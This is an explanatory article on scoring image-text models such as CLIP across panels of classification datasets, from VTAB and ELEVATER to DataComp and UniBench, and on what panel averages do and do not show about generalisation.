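# Evaluating image-text models on many classification benchmarks at once: what broad coverage reveals about generalisation and what it hides

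## How image-text models are scored on many datasets

An image-text model learns from pairs of images and texts. It can judge how well a text fits an image or answer questions about the image. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Older image classifiers chose from a fixed list of categories, and using a different list meant collecting labelled images and training again. CLIP can be given a new list as text, without retraining. Because the same model can classify dog breeds, satellite photographs and handwritten digits, researchers began testing it and its successors on twenty to fifty classification datasets at once.

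A collection of datasets used to score image-text models is called a panel. Results on a panel are usually summarised as a macro average, the mean of the dataset scores, which counts each dataset equally regardless of its size. Developers often take a higher average as evidence that a model generalises better, meaning that it will also do well on images and tasks outside the panel. The strength of that evidence depends on how each score was produced and how the datasets were chosen.

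### Learning from pairs

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. These pairs are CLIP's pretraining data, meaning the data a model learns from before it is evaluated. The team searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, mostly words and phrases from English Wikipedia, and kept at most 20,000 pairs per query so that common subjects would not crowd out rare ones.

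CLIP consists of two neural networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, a vector, and a text encoder turns a piece of text into a vector of the same length. Training is contrastive, which means that the model learns by telling true pairs from false ones. From a batch of N pairs the model computes N image vectors and N text vectors and compares every image with every text. Of the N × N resulting similarities, N belong to true pairs and the remaining N² − N to mismatches. If sᵢⱼ stands for the scaled similarity of image i and text j, training minimises

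L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ) ) + log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σₖ exp(sₖᵢ) ) ]

The first logarithm rewards the model for picking the right text for image i out of all the texts in the batch, and the second for picking the right image for text i out of all the images. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each training step resembles a classification test with 32,768 classes and one example of each.

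They had first tried to make the model write out the caption of each image. ImageNet is a dataset of 1.28 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 classes, and a network trained to write captions learned to recognise those classes three times more slowly than a simpler one that predicted only which words occur in the caption. Replacing word prediction with the contrastive objective made learning another four times more efficient.

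### Zero-shot classification

A model that can match texts to images can also classify, provided that someone writes the classes as texts. Zero-shot classification assigns an image to one of a dataset's classes from the class names alone, without training on that dataset. The procedure has six steps:

1. The image encoder turns the image into a vector, which the software rescales to length one.
2. Each class name goes into a prompt template, a sentence such as "a photo of a {label}", and the text encoder turns each finished sentence into a vector, also of length one.
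3. The software takes the cosine similarity of the image vector with each text vector. For vectors of length one this is the sum of the products of their entries, and it is larger the more closely the two point in the same direction.
4. It multiplies the similarities by a scale factor that the model learned in training and that Radford and colleagues capped at 100.
5. A softmax turns the scaled similarities into probabilities: it raises the number e to the power of each one and divides by the sum of the results.
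6. The class with the largest probability is the prediction.

Suppose the image shows a fox, the dataset has three classes (fox, dog and cat), and the scale factor is 100. The calculation below uses invented similarities.

| Prompt | Cosine similarity | After scaling | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| a photo of a fox | 0.27 | 27 | 95.0% |
| a photo of a dog | 0.24 | 24 | 4.7% |
| a photo of a cat | 0.21 | 21 | 0.2% |

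The model predicts "fox", which counts as correct. The scale factor turns small differences in similarity into large differences in probability. Without it, the three probabilities would be 34.3%, 33.3% and 32.3%. Scaling does not affect accuracy, because it leaves the order of the classes unchanged and accuracy depends only on which class comes first.

The list of classes affects the prediction. If the dataset also contained the class "coyote", and that prompt reached a similarity of 0.28, the model would get the same image wrong. The procedure also cannot return "none of these", so it would label a photograph of a rabbit as a fox, a dog or a cat. A zero-shot score therefore depends on both the model and the list of class names. It should also be compared with the chance level, the score expected from guessing, which is 50% for two equally common classes and 0.1% for the thousand classes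 of ImageNet.

Most evaluations use several templates per class. Radford and colleagues averaged the text vectors of 80 templates for each ImageNet class, including "a photo of a big {label}" and "a photo of a small {label}". For other datasets, they adapted the wording to the subject, for instance by adding "a type of pet" for cat and dog breeds. Such wording changes the score. Averaging adds almost no computation, because the software computes the class vectors once and reuses them for every image.

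The term "zero-shot" can be confusing because it has two meanings. In earlier research, it referred to classes that were absent from the model's training data. An experimenter might train a model on 150 species of birds and test it on 50 others. Radford and colleagues widened the term to cover datasets on which the model has not been trained. CLIP's result on a fox dataset is therefore zero-shot, even though CLIP may have been trained on many captioned photographs of foxes.

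### The linear probe

A second scoring method uses labelled images instead of class names. The evaluator freezes the image encoder, runs the dataset's training images through it, and fits a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to the resulting features. For an image with feature vector h, the probe computes a score wₖ · h + bₖ for each class k and predicts the class with the highest score. The weights wₖ and offsets bₖ are fitted to the labelled training images. Radford and colleagues fitted their probes by logistic regression. They used a validation split to choose the strength of the penalty on large weights, then measured accuracy on test images not used in the fitting.

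Zero-shot classification has almost the same mathematical form as a probe. Each class has a weight vector, and the model assigns the image to the class with the highest product, but the weights are the text encoder's embeddings of the class names. A probe can succeed whenever the image features separate the classes, even if the text encoder represents the names poorly, whereas zero-shot classification needs the features to match the name embeddings. Radford and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP scored 10 to 25 percentage points below a probe trained on CLIP's own features on most of their 27 datasets, so a low zero-shot score does not by itself show that the image features lack the information needed to separate the classes.

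The alternative is fine-tuning, which takes more compute because it adjusts the whole network by training on the new dataset. It usually gives higher accuracy. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, found that it beat logistic regression on frozen features in 179 of 192 combinations of dataset and model. Radford and colleagues still preferred the probe. They argued that fine-tuning can hide a poor pretrained representation by repairing it, and that it has many more settings to tune. Their comparison of 66 models on 27 datasets already required 1,782 separate evaluations.

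### How the panels came together

Today's panels all derive from the 12 datasets used by Kornblith and colleagues, whose study predates CLIP and includes no image-text models. The researchers tested whether networks that do better on ImageNet also do better on other datasets. They evaluated 16 networks using logistic regression, fine-tuning and training from scratch. All 12 datasets contain photographs. Four cover everyday objects (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, PASCAL VOC 2007 and Caltech-101), and six cover fine-grained categories, meaning subtypes of one kind of thing (dishes, birds, cars, aircraft, pets and flowers). The other two cover textures and scenes.

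A year later, Zhai, Puigcerver and colleagues at Google (2019) covered a wider range of tasks in *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark*. They first defined what a panel of datasets should estimate. They imagined a distribution of tasks, informally all those "that a human can solve, from visual input alone", and defined a learning method's score as its expected performance on a task drawn from that distribution, given a fixed number of labelled examples. Nobody can draw from such a distribution, so they approximated the expectation by the mean accuracy on 19 hand-picked tasks. Their definition states clearly what an average over datasets might mean, and shows that this meaning depends on which tasks are chosen.

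The 19 tasks of the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark, or VTAB, fall into three groups:

- **Natural** (seven tasks): ordinary photographs. Six of the seven datasets also appear among Kornblith's twelve, and the seventh consists of house numbers from Google's street-level pictures.
- **Specialised** (four tasks): images from special equipment, namely two sets of aerial or satellite images, microscope images of lymph nodes, and photographs of the retina.
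- **Structured** (eight tasks): questions about the layout of a scene, such as how many objects it contains, how far away the nearest car is, or at what angle a toy stands. Most of the images are computer-generated.

Zhai and colleagues turned many of the structured tasks into classification by dividing distances, positions and angles into ranges and treating each range as a class. To check that people can learn such tasks by looking, they gave human raters 20 examples per class on six of them, without explaining the classes. The raters did better than guessing on all six, but by very different margins. They scored 99% at counting objects and 49% at judging distance in a computer-generated maze, where guessing gives 33%. The main version of VTAB allows 1,000 labelled examples per task, on which Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned each network. They forbade pretraining on images from the evaluation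 tasks, labelled or not.

CLIP's panel combined these two lines. Radford and colleagues took all 12 of Kornblith's datasets and added 15, because the older selection might favour tasks resembling ImageNet and didn't test several things CLIP had learned to do, such as reading text or recognising places. Five of the additions are tasks that VTAB had used: two on satellite and aerial images, one on lymph nodes, one on counting and one on the distance to a car. Others cover handwritten digits, traffic signs, facial expressions, hateful memes and human actions, the last using the middle frame of a video clip. The panel also includes ImageNet itself.

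Radford and colleagues made two of the 15. For Country211, they took photographs with GPS coordinates from a public collection, and a model has to identify which of 211 countries each was taken in. For Rendered SST2, they took sentences from a collection labelled by sentiment and turned them into images of black text on a white background. A model has to read the sentence from the image and decide whether it is positive or negative. The test sets range from 500 images, for counting and for memes, to 50,000 for ImageNet, and a macro average gives them all the same weight. The linear probes use the 27 datasets, but some of the zero-shot results in the same paper cover 36, so "the CLIP average" can refer to more than one set.

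By 2022 several groups were publishing image-text models, each with its own choice of datasets and its own way of adapting models to them. In response, Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) introduced *ELEVATER*, a public standard with 20 classification datasets, 35 datasets for locating objects in images, and software to run them. Most of the classification datasets, including Country211, come from CLIP's panel. Li and colleagues added a range of protocols, scoring models zero-shot, with 5, 20 or 50 labelled images per class, and with the full training set, using both linear probes and fine-tuning. They also supplied dictionary definitions and machine-written descriptions of the classes, for researchers who want to give a model more than a class name.

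ELEVATER shows how much the details of a protocol can matter. Radford and colleagues had reported that zero-shot CLIP was as good as a linear probe trained on four images per class, which suggested that a class name is about as informative as four labelled images. Li and colleagues found there that a few labelled images always beat none when the adaptation also uses the text encoder. A probe that starts from random weights makes no use of the class names, which is part of the reason zero-shot CLIP looked surprisingly strong in comparison.

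After that, the panels grew mostly by merging. In *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues reported a zero-shot average over VTAB+, an enlarged version of VTAB with 35 datasets. They used it to compare OpenAI's models with open models of the same design pretrained on different data, and they took the prompts from earlier papers.

Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023), in *DATACOMP*, went to 38 tasks. Their benchmark turns the usual contest around: the training code and the computing budget stay fixed, participants compete by assembling better pretraining data, and the panel measures how good the resulting model is. Of the 38 tasks, 35 are classification and three are retrieval, in which the model has to find the image that belongs to a text or the reverse. The 35 break down by origin as follows:

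- 22 come from CLIP's panel. Gadre and colleagues dropped the other five because of licences, because they were in video format, or because the original data were no longer available.
- Six are altered or newly collected counterparts of ImageNet, among them one of sketches and one of everyday objects in unusual positions. They test distribution shift, a systematic difference between the test images and the images that serve as the reference.
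- Two more come from VTAB, in addition to 11 VTAB tasks that CLIP's panel already held.
- Three come from WILDS, a collection of datasets about distribution shift in practical settings: wildlife cameras, tissue slides and satellite images.
- Two, Dollar Street and GeoDE, show household and everyday objects from different income levels and world regions.

This list still includes eleven of Kornblith's twelve datasets, all but the birds, but only three of the eight tasks in VTAB's structured group. The evaluation protocol influenced the choice of tasks, because Gadre and colleagues left out VTAB datasets that they considered unsuited to zero-shot evaluation. It is hard, for example, to say in a caption-like sentence that a toy stands at an angle between 40 and 60 degrees.

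DataComp's average also mixes different measures. Most tasks use plain accuracy. Dollar Street and GeoDE use worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the income level or region where the model does worst, and the retrieval tasks use their own measures. All scoring is zero-shot. To support this choice, Gadre and colleagues compared zero-shot scores with linear probes and found that the two ranked models almost identically, with a rank correlation of at least 0.99. They checked this only on ImageNet, so the result is weak evidence about tasks such as counting or tissue classification, where class names may match image features less well.

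UniBench, a 2024 collection of more than fifty benchmarks, is larger still. It includes tests of counting and spatial relations as well as the familiar classification datasets.

| Panel | Size | Kinds of task | Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kornblith and colleagues | 12 | Objects, fine-grained categories, textures, scenes | Probe on frozen features, fine-tuning, training from scratch |
| VTAB, by Zhai and colleagues | 19 | Natural, specialised and structured | Fine-tuning on 1,000 labelled examples per task |
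| CLIP's panel, by Radford and colleagues | 27 | As Kornblith, plus digits, printed text, places, actions, satellite and medical images, counting | Linear probe and zero-shot |
| ELEVATER, by Li and colleagues | 20, and 35 for object detection | Mostly from CLIP's panel | Zero-shot, few-shot and full training sets; probe and fine-tuning |
| VTAB+, by Cherti and colleagues | 35 | VTAB and further classification datasets | Zero-shot |
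| DataComp, by Gadre and colleagues | 38 (35 classification, 3 retrieval) | CLIP's panel, ImageNet variants, VTAB, WILDS, household objects worldwide, retrieval | Zero-shot |

### The shared software and its present use

Few research groups now assemble a panel of datasets by hand, and many use *CLIP Benchmark*, a free program from LAION, which also publishes open image-text datasets. The user names a model and a dataset, or a collection such as "vtab+" or "imagenet_robustness", and the program downloads the images, runs the evaluation and writes the scores to a file. It handles zero-shot classification, retrieval and captioning, and it fits linear probes on full training sets or on a few examples per class.

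In the program's standard storage format, a dataset for zero-shot classification comes with a file of class names and a file of prompt templates, many of which LAION credits to earlier research projects. Two groups that use the same files therefore test their models with the same class names and prompts, which makes their scores comparable. However, a poorly chosen class name also carries over into every paper that uses the default files. Users can substitute their own files.

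Two recent papers used LAION's software to test changes to CLIP's training objective. In *SuperCLIP*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) added a second objective that requires the image encoder to predict the individual words of the caption. Average zero-shot performance over 38 datasets rose from 43.4% to 44.5% for their smaller model and from 45.7% to 48.6% for the larger one. *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026) took one of OpenAI's original CLIP models from 2021, trained it further with three different objectives, and compared the results on 37 classification datasets and three retrieval datasets. Across 108 scores from these datasets, the paper's method beat the standard one by an average of 0.49 points.

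Both papers use the panel to choose between training methods, and in both the methods differ by a few points or less. Both groups used other tests for other kinds of model. The Prague and Sofia group also trained encoders on images without any text. These encoders can't do zero-shot classification, so the group scored them with linear probes and a nearest-neighbour method on ten transfer datasets, ImageNet and variants of ImageNet. Zhao and colleagues connected their image encoder to a language model so that the combined system could answer questions in words. They tested it on eight benchmarks for such systems instead of the 38 datasets, and most of the eight are sets of questions about pictures.

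## The argument from a broad panel to generalisation

Zhao and colleagues raised a model's average score across 38 datasets by one to three points. The model may have become better at handling new photographs, sketches, new kinds of question, or things missing from its training data. Researchers call all four abilities "generalisation", but a panel average is better evidence for some of them than for others.

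### Four senses of generalisation

The most modest sense is accuracy on new images of the same kind. A model learns from some photographs of foxes, dogs and cats, and the test uses other photographs from the same source. The score is the average error over n test images:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f(xᵢ) is the model's answer for image i, yᵢ is the correct label, and ℓ is the error, such as 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions under which this number is a good estimate of the error on an unlimited number of such images. The model must be independent of the test images, the images must be independent draws from one population, and there must be enough of them.

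A second sense is accuracy under distribution shift, for instance on drawings of foxes or on foxes filmed at night. The boundary between "the same kind" and a shift is hard to draw. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) built a new ImageNet test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could, and existing classifiers still lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy. They attributed the loss to subtle differences in how the two teams collected the images.

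A new task requires a different kind of answer, such as the number of foxes in the picture or the distance to the nearest one. In *Zero-Data Learning of New Tasks*, Larochelle, Erhan and Bengio (2008) imagined an agent that receives a specification of a problem and attempts it with very few examples or none.

The last sense concerns concepts absent from training. A model trained without any pictures or mentions of foxes would have to recognise one from what it had learned about other animals.

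### The two meanings of zero-shot

In its older sense, "zero-shot" means generalising to concepts absent from the training data. In *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009) considered this the normal situation, because the world contains tens of thousands of kinds of object and few have labelled images.

Their approach describes every class by attributes, such as "striped" or "hooved". A model learns to detect the attributes on classes for which it has images. Given a picture x from an unseen class, it estimates how probable each attribute is and chooses the class whose description fits best. Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Learning*, write the rule as

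prediction = argmax over c of Πₘ p(aₘᶜ | x) / p(aₘᶜ)

where aₘᶜ is the value of attribute m for class c, p(aₘᶜ | x) is the probability that the image has that value, and p(aₘᶜ) is how common the value is among the training classes. A model that has learned stripes from tigers and hooves from horses could in this way identify a zebra.

The experiment depends on the test classes being absent from the training data, but often they weren't. Many researchers took their image features from networks pretrained on ImageNet, which contains 6 of the 10 test classes in one widely used animal dataset and 7 of the 12 in another dataset. Xian and colleagues argued that such pretraining violates the zero-shot condition and proposed new splits of the datasets.

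By their rule, CLIP's ImageNet score is not a zero-shot result. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database of English word meanings, and Radford and colleagues added every missing WordNet entry to the list of search queries they used to collect CLIP's pretraining data. They had therefore searched for captions naming each ImageNet class before testing CLIP on them.

Radford and colleagues treated zero-shot transfer to unseen datasets as a proxy for performing unseen tasks. In their view, a dataset measures performance on a task for a particular distribution of images. They could name the task and the distribution for some datasets, such as the house-number dataset, which measures the transcription of street numbers in Google's street-level photographs. But they found it unclear what "real" task CIFAR-10 measures. It consists of tiny pictures in ten classes, such as frogs, ships and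 trucks, and its purpose was to help researchers compare classification methods. On datasets like this, they wrote, zero-shot transfer tests robustness to distribution shift more than generalisation to new tasks.

The average over CLIP's panel combines results from different kinds of generalisation. CIFAR-10 mainly tests distribution shift, while object counting is closer to a new task. No dataset was chosen because its concepts were missing from the pretraining data. The lymph node slides may come closest to testing unfamiliar concepts, but Radford and colleagues doubted that a zero-shot test on them is meaningful, since almost no human without prior experience could pass it either.

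### Four premises

Papers that report a panel average rarely explain why a higher one should indicate better generalisation. The reasoning needs at least four premises:

1. The test data are new to the model in the relevant sense.
2. Each score measures the ability that its dataset's name suggests.
3. The datasets are a fair sample of the tasks that the claim covers.
4. The average keeps the information that the claim needs.

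Therefore, a model with a higher average generalises better.

The argument treats test images as a sample of all images of their kind, and datasets as a sample of all tasks. ImageNet's 50,000 test images make its score quite precise, but the inference to all tasks relies on a few dozen datasets that researchers picked by hand.

The test data are not new if the pretraining data contain the test images. If the claim is about unfamiliar concepts, its premise can fail even when no test image was copied, because pretraining on thousands of captioned photographs of other foxes is enough to make foxes familiar.

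A score doesn't measure the named ability if a model can earn it in some other way, for example by recognising an animal's usual background. A model can also lose points for a reasonable answer, since Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an estimate that about 20% of ImageNet images have several plausible labels. One check is whether two tests of the same skill rank models in the same order. *BenchBrowser* (2026) compares existing benchmarks with test items retrieved for particular uses. The rankings agreed for some uses and partly reversed for others, even when the items were on the right topic.

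The datasets are not a fair sample if they were chosen partly for convenience, for instance because their classes are easy to name. A fixed sample can also become less informative with reuse. Zhai and colleagues warned that methods could become adapted to their particular 19 tasks, which they called "meta-overfitting".

An average over many tasks can hide a trade-off between them. In Zhai and colleagues' experiments, a network pretrained with all of ImageNet's labels averaged 65.6% over the 19 tasks, against 59.6% for the best self-supervised network, which learned from the images without their labels. But the self-supervised networks as a group did slightly better on questions about the layout of a scene. Someone who needs a model to judge distances could choose the wrong kind of pretraining by looking only at the average.

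If a premise is false, the conclusion may still be true, but the average no longer supports it. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite the measurement theorist Michael Kane, who compared such an inference to a bridge that can become impassable if one span fails. They recommend finding the weakest premise and then narrowing the claim to what the evidence supports. For ImageNet, they conclude that absolute error rates are weak evidence about image classification in general, while the ranking of the models generalises much better.

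### Two imagined models

Suppose a model has memorised every image in the panel, together with its label, and has learned nothing else. It would score 100% on every dataset but could only guess on any other image. Even if the datasets were a perfect sample of human visual tasks and the average preserved everything of interest, it would be false to conclude that the model generalises. The argument therefore requires test data that the model has not seen.

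A different hypothetical model, the saturated model, has training data that covers every kind of image, including every dog breed in every light, every kind of tissue slide and every type of satellite scene, but none of the panel's own test images. It scores 95% on the panel and 95% on fresh images from the same sources. Does it generalise?

There is a good case that the saturated model does generalise. It gives correct answers for images it has never seen, which is what statisticians ordinarily mean by generalisation. It will also do well on sketches and night photographs, since it was trained on plenty of both. A biologist sorting wildlife camera pictures has no reason to care whether the model succeeds because it was trained on many similar images or because it can reason about unfamiliar ones. On this view, broad training is how a model comes to generalise, so it would be odd to count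 that training against it.

The case for saying no starts from the fact that models can reach 95% in different ways. A third model might have seen far less and reach the same score by working out unfamiliar classes from their descriptions. The panel scores would not distinguish it from the model that had seen more. Yet the two might perform very differently on a product launched next year or on images from a new type of microscope, where someone who takes generalisation to mean handling absent concepts would expect a difference. Moritz Hardt, in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, compares the problem to an exam in which a weaker student has prepared more thoroughly than a better one.

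Both answers are right, but about different claims. The saturated model's score supports the claim that it will be accurate on the kinds of image it was trained on, but is no evidence of how it would perform on something new. "New in the relevant sense" therefore has no fixed meaning, and published rules define it differently. Zhai and colleagues' ban on pretraining with images from the evaluation tasks would exclude the memoriser but admit the saturated model, while Xian and colleagues' rule would exclude both.

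The same question applies to real models in a milder form. Radford and colleagues compared zero-shot CLIP with a linear probe on the features of ResNet-50, an older network trained on ImageNet. CLIP was 28.9 points ahead on car models and 12.5 points behind on flower species. Both datasets test fine-grained recognition, so a general ability to make fine distinctions would not explain the contrast. Radford and colleagues suspected that the contrast mainly reflected how much each model's training data had covered the two subjects, in which case the scores partly measure pretraining coverage.

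Hardt suggests fine-tuning each model on the same task-specific data before comparing them. This would make the comparison fairer when one model has already trained on more data relevant to the task, but the result would no longer be a zero-shot score.

### Whether any panel can measure general ability

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji and colleagues, 2021) argues that adding datasets until the panel covers everything cannot repair the argument. The title refers to a children's book in which Grover, a character from *Sesame Street*, visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. He walks through rooms devoted to carrots, tall things and things found on a wall, then opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outside.

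Raji and colleagues compare a benchmark to a museum with a finite number of rooms, where somebody with particular interests and resources decided what to include. Adding tasks makes a benchmark bigger but not complete, and there is no agreed list of visual tasks that would show what is missing. They make the same objection to GLUE, a panel of language tasks assembled largely from existing datasets. GLUE looked general because it had many tasks, although nobody had shown that those tasks together make up language understanding. Raji and colleagues accept benchmarks as tests of specific, well-described tasks but object to presenting them as measures of general ability.

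The objection is hard to answer if a panel average is meant to measure a model's absolute ability. A common reply is that it need not, because developers mostly want to know which of two models or methods is better. An incomplete panel could show this if models that do better on it also tend to do better on tasks outside it.

There is good evidence that this can happen. In the experiment by Recht and colleagues, accuracy fell on the new ImageNet images, but the ranking of the classifiers barely changed. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, built a dataset that differs much more from the original. It matches ImageNet's size, with 1,000 classes and 1,000 images per class, but uses classes that ImageNet lacks and images selected by their web captions, without human labelling. They trained nine network designs on it from scratch, from AlexNet (2012) to recent ones, with the same tuning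 budget for each. Accuracy ran from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the nine designs ranked in the same order on both datasets.

*Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (2026) provides similar evidence from hospital data. Its comparisons between algorithms on randomly generated prediction tasks largely agreed with those on clinically meaningful tasks, with agreement ranging from 76% to 92% across six pairings of task type and dataset. The paper used only two datasets, and it still recommends clinically meaningful tasks for deciding whether to use a model in practice.

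These results only partly support the comparative reply. Salaudeen and Hardt retrained every network on the same images, so their finding concerns network designs, and they caution against extending it to benchmarks used to measure a model's capabilities. Image-text models come already trained, often on different and undisclosed data, and their ranking is less stable. In *LOVM* (2023), a study of how to choose an image-text model from a written description of the task, the correct ranking of models varied between datasets, and ranking them by ImageNet accuracy did not capture this variation. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, found that rankings from more diverse panels are more sensitive to irrelevant changes.

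Ranking models does not remove the need for new test data, because a model that had memorised the panel would come first in any ranking. The argument that a panel only needs to compare models is strongest when those models have learned from the same pretraining data, as when a laboratory tests two training objectives. It is weaker for a contest between pretraining datasets, such as DataComp, where a higher average may come from data that teach a model more about images in general or from data that happen to resemble the panel.

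## What many datasets reveal that one does not

A panel of datasets can be useful even if its average score doesn't measure general ability. Two models that score alike on ImageNet can differ widely at classifying satellite photographs or types of car, and only testing them on those tasks will show it. Several times, researchers have reached a different conclusion about which model or training method was better after adding datasets.

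### From 12 datasets to 27

Radford and colleagues compared CLIP with earlier networks by fitting linear probes, first on Kornblith's 12 datasets and then on their own 27. Their best CLIP model beat the best earlier network by an average of 2.6 percentage points on the 12 datasets and 5 points on the 27. The larger set also reversed the ranking of two other networks. BiT-M, trained on labelled photographs, scored higher than SimCLRv2, trained on unlabelled ones, on the 12 datasets but lower on the 27.

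The 12 datasets resemble ImageNet, which helps networks trained on similar labels, and they do not test reading printed text, locating photographs or recognising human actions. CLIP made some of its largest gains over the strongest earlier network, an EfficientNet from Google, on these omitted tasks. It was also 14.7 points ahead on German traffic signs. Radford and colleagues suspected that this gap arose because ImageNet has a single class for all traffic and street signs, so training on its labels does not require a network to distinguish between them. The EfficientNet had its biggest advantage over CLIP on ImageNet itself.

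CLIP's larger lead is somewhat biased evidence, because its developers chose the additional datasets partly to cover skills they knew CLIP had. The reversal between SimCLRv2 and BiT-M is more convincing, because CLIP's developers made neither network and neither was trained on captions.

### The scores behind an average

Radford and colleagues compared zero-shot CLIP with the ResNet-50 probe on all 27 datasets, training the probe on each dataset's full set of labelled training images. CLIP was far ahead on car models and well behind on flowers, and it trailed by even more on several other datasets.

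| Dataset | Task | CLIP's lead over the probe, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | Car models | +28.9 |
| Country211 | Country of a photograph | +23.2 |
| Food-101 | Dishes | +22.5 |
| Kinetics-700 | Human actions | +14.5 |
| Rendered SST2 | Sentiment of a printed sentence | +12.4 |
| ImageNet | Objects in 1,000 classes | +1.9 |
| DTD | Textures | −16.6 |
| CLEVR Counts | Number of objects | −18.2 |
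| GTSRB | German traffic signs | −18.4 |
| PatchCamelyon | Tumour tissue in lymph nodes | −19.5 |
| KITTI Distance | Distance to the nearest car | −34.0 |
| EuroSAT | Land use in satellite images | −37.1 |

CLIP was ahead on 16 of the 27 datasets, but its losses were larger on average than its wins, so the mean difference across all 27 is −1.9 points. That mean makes the two look almost equal, yet they were within two points of each other on only four datasets. ImageNet is one of the four, and a researcher who had tested only ImageNet would have expected a close result on EuroSAT too and been wrong by 39 points.

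The individual scores are also more useful for explaining the models' behaviour. CLIP did well on both datasets of human actions, and Radford and colleagues speculated that captions teach a model about verbs, whereas ImageNet's labels are nouns. Its worst results came on specialised or abstract tasks, such as classifying lymph node slides, counting objects and recognising traffic signs. Most people couldn't classify the slides either, but Radford and colleagues noted that people without special training can do the other two tasks, so a lack of expert knowledge doesn't explain all the failures.

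Another comparison by Radford and colleagues shows that class names help more on some datasets than on others. For each dataset, they estimated how many labelled images per class a probe on CLIP's own features needs to match CLIP's zero-shot score. The median was 5.4, but the estimates ranged from less than one image to 184. On two datasets, one labelled image per class worked better than the class names. On those two, a few labels may help more than a larger image encoder. Zero-shot CLIP came within three points of a probe trained on all the labels in only five datasets. All five consist of everyday objects, animals or food.

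### Different training methods suit different tasks

CLIP and ResNet-50 differ in their data, design and training objective, so we can't tell from their scores which of these matters. Zhai and colleagues controlled for more of these differences. They compared 18 methods on VTAB's 19 tasks, using the same or very similar network designs throughout. All the networks were first trained on ImageNet images, except those that started from random weights. In one experiment, they searched widely for the best settings for four of the methods, with 1,000 labelled examples per task. The table shows the accuracy of three of these four.

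| Task | From scratch | Pretrained on ImageNet's labels | Pretrained on labels and rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog breeds | 48.0% | 90.4% | 88.6% |
| Objects in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 20.4% | 48.9% | 42.6% |
| Number of objects | 66.0% | 78.8% | 96.2% |
| Distance in a rendered scene | 59.2% | 58.3% | 58.1% |
| Camera elevation | 79.1% | 57.8% | 53.6% |
| Mean of all 19 tasks | 59.2% | 71.2% | 71.5% |

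The network in the last column had an extra pretraining task, predicting how far an image had been rotated. This task changed the mean by only 0.3 points, but it raised accuracy at counting by 17.4 points and lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 6.3.

A network pretrained on ImageNet's labels scored 21 points lower at judging camera elevation than one with no pretraining. Zhai and colleagues suggest that such pretraining teaches networks to ignore information that these tasks need. For example, ignoring the viewing angle helps a network recognise a cat from any side. Testing only on ordinary photographs would have shown the benefit of this pretraining but not the drawback. The drawback also depends on the number of labels available for the task. With the full training sets, the pretrained network was 4.5 points ahead on camera elevation, and all three networks counted almost perfectly.

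Testing on a wider range of tasks also showed that fine-tuning and linear probes often ranked the methods differently, especially on specialised and structured tasks. One image generator's features beat those of two self-supervised methods under a linear probe but lost clearly to both after fine-tuning.

Zhai and colleagues tested the value of variety more directly by comparing VTAB with the Visual Decathlon, an earlier set of ten datasets, nine of which consist of natural images. Methods that ranked highly on VTAB were more likely to do well on new tasks than methods that ranked highly on the Decathlon. This supports the case for breadth, although VTAB's developers ran the comparison themselves, and VTAB has more tasks as well as more varied ones.

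### Few labels and many

ELEVATER also varied the number of labelled examples. Li and colleagues compared CLIP with a vision transformer of the same size trained on 14 million labelled images. With five labelled images per class, a linear probe averaged 65.4% over 20 datasets on CLIP's features and 56.0% on the other network's. Fine-tuning both networks on the full training sets gave averages of 80.35% and 80.39%. CLIP's advantage is therefore useful when labels are scarce but may disappear when there are many. Li and colleagues think that a large training set gradually outweighs what a network learned beforehand.

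Two smaller image-text models in the same study show a similar pattern. K-LITE learned from class names and extra information such as dictionary definitions, while UniCL learned without the extra information. K-LITE led by 33.4% to 27.2% in zero-shot classification, but UniCL scored slightly higher with linear probes on the full training sets. The benefit of the extra information also varied by dataset. When Li and colleagues gave it to CLIP, which had not used it in training, zero-shot accuracy improved on only four of the 20 datasets.

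### What improves with more data and larger models

Developers often try to improve image-text models by adding data and parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. In *UniBench*, Al-Tahan, Garrido and colleagues (2024) examined which abilities this improves by running 59 models on 53 benchmarks, which they sorted into seven types and 17 finer capabilities. The models had 38 million to 4.3 billion parameters and were trained on 13 million to 12.8 billion samples. Slides for the later conference presentation list 80 models.

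To isolate the effect of data, Al-Tahan and colleagues compared models that had the same network design but were trained on datasets differing in size by a factor of up to 1,000. More data brought large gains on tasks such as object recognition, but scores on two types of benchmark stayed almost flat. One type, which they call reasoning, includes counting objects and judging distances or poses. The other, relations, tests whether a model can choose the right caption for a picture over a wrong one with similar words, such as a caption that swaps the colours of a horse and a cat.

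They then kept the training data fixed and increased the model's size elevenfold, from 86 million parameters to about one billion. Performance on reasoning and relations improved by 3.41%, compared with 17.4% on the other types. Most of the 53 benchmarks belong to those other types, so an average over all of them would rise with scale and hide the small gains on reasoning and relations. ImageNet would also be a poor substitute for the whole collection, since accuracy on it correlates weakly or negatively with accuracy on 18 of the 53 benchmarks.

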